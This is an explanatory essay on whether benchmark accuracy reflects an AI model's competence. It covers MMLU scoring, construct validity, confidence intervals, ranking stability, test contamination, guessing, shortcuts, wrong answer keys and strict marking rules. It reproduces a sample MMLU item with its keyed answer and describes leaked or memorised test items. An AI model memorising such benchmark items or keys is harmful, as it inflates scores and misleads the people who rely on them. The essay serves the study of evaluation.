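# Does Per-Item Benchmark Accuracy Measure an AI Model's Competence?

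## What is a benchmark score, and what is it taken to show?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI models and compare the results, usually as one percentage per model. In the 1960s and 1970s, before modern AI, buyers were already running standard programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. From the mid-1980s, researchers at IBM and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought shared data and a neutral scorer to speech recognition and machine translation. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount this history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, and add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its common way to compare methods.

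Scores now matter well outside research. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Benchmarks are also cheap to run. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

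### From questions to a percentage

A benchmark's makers start with something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, then pick a task that seems to require it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, gives GSM8K as a simple example. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they chose grade-school word problems as the task. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

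MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a larger example, still a standard one in 2026, and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students gather 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The researchers set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, and used the rest as the test. Their paper reports 14,079 test questions, while *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a statistical audit of the benchmark, reports 14,042.

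An *item* is a question together with the rule for marking its answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces an MMLU item about bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The options are (A) a colorless gas, (B) a red-brown volatile liquid, (C) a colorless volatile liquid and (D) a yellow metallic solid. The *answer key*, the stored list of correct answers, has B for this item.

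The evaluator next chooses the prompt, the text given to the model. In the usual MMLU set-up, it opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, continues with the five worked examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and Hendrycks and colleagues count the most probable letter as its answer. The model cannot abstain or earn credit for an explanation. These choices affect the score. On the same questions, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% with five examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none.

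Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because free-form text is hard to mark and has no standard metric. A correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and a program that compares text character by character will miss most of them. Many benchmarks ask for written answers anyway, but simple marking rules are still the most common. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, and 40.7% used no other metric.

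What remains is arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of items, and let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the model's answer to item *i* matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

In *per-item accuracy*, the evaluator marks each item alone and counts all items equally. Suppose a model answers three of six law items and all four chemistry items correctly. Its accuracy is 7/10, or 70%. If the evaluator instead averaged the accuracies for the two subjects, 50% and 100%, the result would be 75%. Per-item accuracy gives more influence to subjects with more items, and MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of the data in which subjects range from 91 to 1,534 items, so the largest counts about seventeen times as much as the smallest.

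A model that guessed blindly among the four options would score 25% on average. If it knew the answers to a share *k* of the items and guessed blindly on the others, its expected accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. The assumption is crude, because partial knowledge often rules out an option or two. For the top of the scale, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would reach about 89.8%, using the results of 95th-percentile candidates in real examinations where such results existed and educated guesses where they didn't. GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely around its average. It got 69% of the items on US foreign policy right and 26% of those in college chemistry, which is hardly better than chance. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but evaluators still compute the score in the same way.

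### Competence and performance

The formula uses only the model's outputs from one occasion, but people who quote a score usually want to know what the model can do.

Noam Chomsky made this distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), using *competence* for a speaker's knowledge of a language and *performance* for its actual use in concrete situations. Ordinary talk is full of false starts and changes of plan, but these don't show that the speaker doesn't know the grammar. In Chomsky's account, performance would directly reflect competence only for an ideal speaker with no memory limits or lapses of attention. For everyone else, performance is evidence about competence, but other things also affect it.

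A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with a student who doesn't know the material but passes a test by cheating, and another who knows it but panics and fails.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, brought the distinction to AI from the study of infants and animals, where researchers have found ways to test whether a failure reflects a lack of competence. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could also explain this. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't require hands. They showed infants objects that seemed to float without support, and the infants stared at them for longer, as if surprised. The earlier failure had been superficial. The same method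 can also support the opposite conclusion. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because the failure remained after the obvious obstacle was removed, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

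Millière and Rathkopf avoid the question of whether "knowledge" applies to a language model by defining performance and competence in more neutral terms. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. On this definition, GPT-3's 43.9% and 37.7% are two performances by one model, whose competence presumably stayed the same unless it learned something from the five examples. But someone has to decide which conditions are ideal, and almost any system will look competent if those conditions include enough help.

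### Four claims from one number

In psychology, a *construct* is something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning and language understanding are both constructs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says that benchmarks measure abstract qualities indirectly, unlike rulers and scales, which measure things that have a settled metric.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Bean and colleagues explain that if a benchmark for intelligence has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Theorists disagree about what validity ultimately is, but most of the practical problems arise before that question, because nobody has said what the score is supposed to establish.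 *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore asks researchers to state the inference they intend to draw from a score and the conditions under which it holds, though it concedes that even stating the inference can be hard.

For a score like MMLU's there are at least four candidates, which run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model got this share of these items right.
2. It would do about as well on other items of the same kind.
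3. It has the ability named in the benchmark's title.
4. It will do well in real use.

The claim about these particular items is close to a plain record, and it requires no theory of what the items measure. It can still be false if the answer key has errors, and it holds only for the prompt and settings that the evaluator used.

The claim that the model would do as well on similar items is a prediction about questions it wasn't asked. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. The difference affects rankings, because one model can be reliably better than another on the fixed set without enough evidence to conclude that it is better on the wider population.

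A claim about ability is a claim about the construct. Hendrycks and colleagues make such a claim for MMLU when they write that high accuracy requires "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability." *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports that practitioners go further and widely read the single MMLU percentage as a measure of general capability, though its own analysis suggests that the items do not all draw on one interchangeable ability. A claim about ability can fail even when the weaker claims hold. For example, a model could have memorized many medical facts and answer new factual questions as well as the old ones, yet still be poor at working through an unfamiliar case.

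Inferring how a model will perform in real use takes a further step. Candidates at the 95th percentile get about 87% on the US medical licensing examinations, which supplied the questions for MMLU's professional medicine section. A model that matched them would have shown that it can choose among printed options after someone else has examined the patient and written up the findings. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise observes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarking has dealt with narrow tasks such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems, while jobs are messier and more open-ended. It also warns of "benchmaxxing," in which developers push up their models' scores while the models lag in the capabilities the benchmarks are meant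 to measure.

The four claims don't form a strict logical chain. A score could predict success at work even if nobody could say which ability produced it, much as an employer may trust a hiring test without knowing why it works. But each claim needs evidence that the weaker ones don't supply, and later sections test each step.

### Can a finite set of questions stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues made an early and influential argument that benchmarks do not measure "general" abilities. They took their title from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After walking through several rooms, he finds a door marked "Everything Else," which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks for "general" abilities likewise claim to cover everything but contain only a limited set of tasks.

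Their two main cases were ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. They objected first to how the contents were chosen. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and format, rather than deriving the tasks from an account of what language understanding involves. The result lacked any test of pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context. The data are also narrower than the word "general" suggests. GLUE covers only English, and in a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. They argue that more data won't fix this, because no collection can include everything.

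Raji and colleagues also worried about how people use the scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI." That is a very strong conclusion to draw from a handful of English-language tasks.

They recommended keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks like speech recognition and machine translation. Those fields had gained from benchmarks because the benchmarks represented specific jobs that people wanted a computer to do. For broader abilities, they recommended other methods, such as systematic test suites and error analysis, though they granted that GLUE can show a model generalizing across the tasks it includes.

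Later evidence supports much of the complaint. Of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from the systematic lack of such evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless." That conclusion goes too far, because a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked. The review shows that in many cases nobody has established whether the benchmark is valid.

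The museum analogy also proves less than it seems to, because a finite sample can represent a much larger population. A poll of a thousand voters can describe an electorate of millions quite accurately, because the pollster knows who the voters are and samples them by a known method. GLUE's finite size is therefore not enough to discredit it. The more damaging part of Raji and colleagues' case is that nobody had defined the set of tasks that "language understanding" covers, and GLUE's makers took what was convenient. MMLU, which Raji and colleagues did not discuss, has a similar weakness, because its questions are the ones that students could find free online. This weakness is common. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed randomly sampled any of their items from a defined set of tasks.

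## How far does a score carry beyond the questions that were asked?

The best defense of plain accuracy is that a benchmark can work like a well-run opinion poll. Suppose an evaluator defines a population of questions, draws some at random, and makes sure the model did not train on them. The share the model gets right then estimates the share it would get right across the whole population. The evaluator doesn't need to know what ability the questions require or how the model finds its answers.

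The condition about training is the *held-out test principle*: developers must keep the test apart from everything they use to build the model. A model that had memorized the answer key would score 100%, but nobody could infer from that score how it would do on other questions. Developers also weaken a test if they try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, because they are then partly selecting for luck on those particular items. Statisticians therefore advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Some evaluators still follow the old advice. NIST, for example, recently announced a program in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden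 data in a closed environment.

### The margin of error

Let *p* be the share of the population that the model would answer correctly. For one item drawn at random, the result *x* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its average is *p*, and its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

Accuracy is the average of *n* such results. If the draws are independent, the variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*), and dividing the total score by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The square root of what is left is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and *p*:

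$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the measured accuracy in its place, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 77.5% to 82.5%. If evaluators drew many such sets of items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain *p*.

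The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a thousand items give about the same precision for a population of a billion questions as for one of a hundred thousand. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164 items, so a score of 80% on it has a margin of about ±6 points. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that evaluators often reuse as a benchmark, supplies 30 problems a year. The formula gives a margin of about ±14 points for the same score on 30 problems, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for a few hundred items or fewer.

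Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

### Items that come in groups

The derivation assumed that each item was a separate draw, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so five questions about it provide less information than five questions about different passages.

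Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If every group has *m* items, the variance grows by the factor

$$\mathrm{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 when items in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when the model always gets the whole group right or the whole group wrong. Suppose the 1,000 items above were five questions on each of 200 passages, with *ρ* = 0.5. The design effect would be 3, the margin would widen from ±2.5 to ±4.3 points, and the test would be worth about 333 independent items.

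Miller calculates a *clustered standard error* directly from the results, by adding a term for how much scores on items in the same group vary together. He tried it on scores from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the benchmark was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error almost doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

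Qiu shows that without the correction, a score can look more precise than it is. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates that can each produce many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and gave them to a small mathematics model. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right value only about half the time.

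Grouping adds less error when the members of a group have little in common. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that a typical AI system's success depended only slightly on which project a task came from. Taking 40 tasks from two projects, rather than at random from all 500, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But two projects are too few to estimate reliably how much projects differ. In Qiu's tests, a correction that resampled whole projects gave intervals that were right 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu's remedy is to estimate *ρ* beforehand from other systems' results.

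### Comparing two models

People often use a benchmark to choose between models, but the models' separate intervals can mislead them. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 77% of the same items right. An evaluator who treated the scores as if they came from unrelated tests would add the variances and get a difference of 3 points, give or take 3.6, so the models would appear tied.

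But both models answered the same questions. If the test happened to contain many easy items, both scores benefited, and that luck cancels out in the difference. The evaluator should therefore subtract the scores item by item. Suppose both models are right on 730 items and both wrong on 160, while A alone is right on 70 and B alone on 40. The models differ only on those last 110 items. Subtracting item by item lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.8 to 1.0 points, and the interval becomes 3 ± 2, so A is reliably ahead on questions of this kind.

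Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no new data, only the item-level results. He also calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models, under plausible assumptions about how strongly their results correlate.

Another problem is that leaderboards compare many models at once. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is quite likely. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analyzed six models on 1,497 shared items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. He concluded that claims that one model ranks above another hold up only when the analyst pairs the models' results on each item and corrects for the number of comparisons.

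### What the interval leaves out

All of this assumes that the items were drawn at random from a population. Miller states this assumption openly and describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Most benchmarks are not built this way. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of benchmarks relied exclusively on random sampling, while 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be available and another 27.0% took some of them that way.

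One response is to make claims only about the benchmark itself, not a wider population of questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats this as the right approach when the benchmark itself is of interest, for example when comparing two models on the same problems. Anyone repeating the test would use the same items, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling error. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 800 of 1,000 items right, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. NIST likewise finds that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. The ±2.5 points make sense only as a claim about other questions, and that claim depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the items.

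Bean and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions can go wrong. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it does on similar problems with large, awkward numbers, which are hard for language models, and a confidence interval computed from AIME results wouldn't show this limitation.

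A bigger sample will not correct a bias in how the questions were selected. Suppose half the questions in a population come from textbooks and half from working practice, and a model gets 90% of the textbook questions and 60% of the others right. Its true accuracy is 75%. If textbook questions are twice as easy to collect, they will make up two thirds of the benchmark, and the model will score about 80%. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the true value. With 100,000 items, the interval shrinks to ±0.25 points around the same wrong score, so the error is just as large but the result looks more reliable. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar simulation, in which the researchers selected responses at about twice the usual rate if users had rejected them. The bias remained as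 the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the right value much less than 95% of the time.

The usual confidence interval is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the sampling had been perfect. It is still useful, because if two models are too close to separate even on that generous assumption, their scores don't justify calling one better. But the real uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark is larger, and the formula doesn't measure how much larger.

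### The ImageNet replication

One way to find out is to build the benchmark again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labeled images, after almost a decade of intense competition on both. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested models from across the decade on 10,000 new images.

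Every model did worse on the new images. The best model on the original ImageNet test fell from 82.9% (95% interval 82.5% to 83.2%) to 72.2%. Accuracies fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could not explain this, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most one point.

Recht and colleagues considered two other explanations. Developers might have tuned their models to the old test over the years, or the new images might differ from the old ones. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, which is evidence against tuning, because their developers had the most chances to tune. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old ImageNet test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the difference was about 1.7 points. The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the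 easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder because of small differences in how people had selected them.

This is reassuring about the models, but it makes the scores look fairly worrying. Researchers carefully tried to copy a benchmark, and a difference they had worked to avoid still changed the results by more than ten times the statistical margin.

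The order of the models barely changed on the new images. Of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list, those originally in 21st, 30th, 64th and 65th place kept their positions. The original leader came third and the original fourth came first, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

### Rankings instead of scores

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in the essay, Hardt uses results like this to build a general defense of benchmarks. He accepts most of the standard complaints, including that researchers game benchmarks and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. Yet competition on benchmarks clearly helped to produce better models, which he explains by arguing that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracies don't, even between similar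 datasets. He therefore regards rankings, rather than measurements of individual models, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* (2024) introduced a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, full of noisy material from the web, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. This is presumably partly because a change that makes every item harder for every model lowers all the scores without changing their order.

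But a ranking supports a weaker conclusion than people usually want. A hospital can use it to learn which of two systems reads scans better, but not whether either is good enough to use. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against applying their result to scores that are read as measures of capability. Rankings are also more likely to be stable when the models' scores are far apart. The ImageNet models in the replication scored from 21% to 83% on the original test, whereas buyers today often choose between models a point or two apart.

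When Quanta Magazine interviewed him in October 2026 for *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Hardt believed that AI benchmarks were fundamentally broken but could be repaired. One problem, he argues in the essay, is that language models are harder to rank than the models of the ImageNet period, which researchers could train on the same images. Language models learn from huge and often secret collections of text, so evaluators can't tell how much each was trained on the kind of task in the test. A weaker model may score higher just because it had more of that training.

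### Do the rankings hold for language models?

Model rankings hold fairly well when only the wording of the questions changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased benchmark questions and, much as with ImageNet, found serious weaknesses in generalization but largely the same order of models.

Accuracy can fall a long way when models are given new versions of the same problems. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn existing problems into programs that generate versions with new numbers and wording, along with the correct answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the average accuracy of 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. Unlike the ImageNet drop, this one doesn't seem to come from harder items. New versions made almost no difference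 on GSM8K, which is easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely circulated. Cheng and colleagues infer that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems. The controls make this persuasive, but all 16 models were tested on the same 30 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

Rankings can mislead when some models are more familiar with a test than others. This happens most plainly when test items leak into some models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that giving zero credit for leaked items changed the order of the models it examined. Practice at the general type of task can also change rankings, even without a leak. In *Training on the Test Task* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models showed no unfair advantage over older ones on ARC and HellaSwag until the researchers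 rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice at multiple choice would explain that pattern, while memorized questions would not. Rankings on MMLU and GSM8K changed significantly once the researchers adjusted for such practice.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the problem on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement was only slightly higher among benchmarks on the same subject, at 0.55 for mathematics. These figures are low given that the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which should have made many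 of the comparisons easy.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement apparently came from unequal preparation.

This is good evidence for a revised version of Hardt's view. Language-model rankings often don't carry over to other benchmarks when models are tested in the usual way. They carry over much better after the models receive equal training, and they then rank the models' potential. Zhang and colleagues recommend this method for people who plan to adapt a model, and accept that ordinary testing remains useful to people who will use one unmodified. Their method is also hard to apply to the models that attract the most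 attention. They tested none above 14 billion parameters, some companies don't readily allow outsiders to train their models further, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data.

The choice of training material can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model for a mathematics test on several different training sets, and its accuracy varied by more than 16 points. They propose training the model on only one solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, rewarding it when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

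Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the original model's. After equal preparation the gap almost vanished, although one version, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task. But the practice may instead have taught the original model some of the same reasoning. To check that practice wasn't just fitting models to particular questions, Wang and Heckel let models practice on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, where accuracy was nearly the same. A model that had learned to reason better would also pass that check.

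## What can make a single item give the wrong verdict?

An item can give the wrong verdict in two ways. In a *false pass*, a model gets credit although it lacks the ability the item is meant to test. In a *false fail*, it has the ability but gets no credit. Confidence intervals and rankings don't account for either error, because both are calculated as if a 1 meant the model could do the item and a 0 meant it couldn't.

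Let *a* be the share of items that a model has the ability to answer, *f* the share of those that end in a false fail, and *g* the share of the others that end in a false pass. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

With perfect marking, *f* and *g* are both 0 and the score equals *a*. False fails lower the score and false passes raise it.

### Guessing

If a model can answer 60% of a set of four-option items and guesses blindly on the rest, *g* is 1/4 and its expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. An evaluator can run the calculation backward. If every item has *m* options,

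$$a = \frac{\text{score} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

which turns the 70% back into (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. The correction takes 10 points off this score but less than 2 points off a score of 95%, so it matters most for weak models.

Correcting for chance can change the order of the models when items differ in format, but not when they all have the same number of options. For *AusClinBench* (2026), Epstein tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Some answers are yes or no, which a model can guess much more easily than the numbers that other questions require. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 before the correction (83.9% to 83.2%) but lower after it (81.9% to 82.1%). Both gaps are far too small to show that either model is better.

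Because the correction assumes blind guessing, it takes off too little when a model can rule out some options and too much when the model picks a tempting wrong one. Some older models also tended to pick options in certain positions. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) made D the right answer to every question. On one set of medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 20.3%, which the formula would convert into an impossible −6%. Benchmark makers can guard against this by spreading the right answers evenly over the positions, so that a model that always picks A is right a quarter of the time, as the formula assumes.

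### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature of an item that lets a test-taker find the answer without the ability being tested. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who never saw the question could correctly pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which takes no knowledge of the subject. But a cleverer test-taker might notice that the other three don't break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. This uses much of the knowledge that the item was written to test, so Balepur and colleagues don't count it as a problem.

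Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's makers had used a language model to write extra wrong options, which apparently made the right ones easier to spot. A model that exploited patterns in the options equally well would have a *g* of 0.41 on MMLU-Pro instead of 0.10. If it could really answer 60% of the items, it would score about 76% instead of 64%.

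That is a worst case, because Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to answer from the options alone. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that can see the question may also answer it without using a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues tried to separate shortcuts from answering the question by having leading models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, ten current models did no better on average on items with shortcuts than on the others. These results suggest that shortcuts inflate the scores of strong models less than the options-only experiments imply.

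Evaluators can also remove the options. Chandak and colleagues had models answer in their own words and used a second model to check each response against the answer key. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and several models changed rank. Not all of the fall comes from false passes, because recalling an answer is harder than recognizing one. Chandak and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the questions, because many made sense only with the options shown.

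### Wrong answer keys

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. After adjusting for subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

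Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong answer marked as correct. In one question, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. In formal logic, one question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two are equivalent. Other faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes ended up as option A, and the real option D disappeared.

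Wrong answer keys lower the score of any model that answers those questions correctly. If all the faulty MMLU questions had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. Its actual score would probably be somewhat higher, because many of the faulty questions are unclear or have two correct answers, and its answers would sometimes match the key on those.

When scores are near the maximum, a less knowledgeable model can outscore a more knowledgeable one. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 65 of them with wrong answer keys. Model A knows every correct answer and scores 935. Model B gets 2% of the correctly keyed questions wrong but has memorized half of the wrong keys, so it scores about 949. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorization. Models usually did worse on faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they did as well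 or better. The law result is weak evidence because many of the questions omit that US law applies, and a model that assumed it did would match the key without having seen it.

Gema and colleagues also report that rankings change when only the sound questions count. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth of ten leading models to joint first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and a single answer separated first place from fifth. A subject score based on so few questions is weak evidence of which model knows virology best.

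Answer keys can also go out of date. One AusClinBench question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever. Epstein took the answer, ten years, from a 2017 review, but the national guideline changed it to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old answer and were marked right. Epstein later corrected the key. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the test couldn't settle whether it met Epstein's 95% standard. If the key were wrong on two of the questions it was marked right on, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the model would clearly fail.

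Attempts to repair a benchmark can add new errors. Balepur and colleagues describe an MMLU-Pro question about how an atomic number changes after an element emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero," but one of the options added as wrong answers is "does not change," so a model that understood the physics would have to choose between two correct answers.

### Marking rules

A strict marking rule can reject a correct answer even when the answer key is right. This could affect many benchmarks, because most of those Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching.

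Epstein investigated why models failed some AusClinBench questions even when given the relevant rule, and found that many had answered correctly but worded or punctuated the answer differently from the key. One wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb," and another typed "2–6" with a dash where the key had a hyphen. Epstein gave 11 such items a fixed list of options and retested the models. On nine of these items, cases where a model failed both with and without the rule fell from 107 to 16. Every model's overall score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

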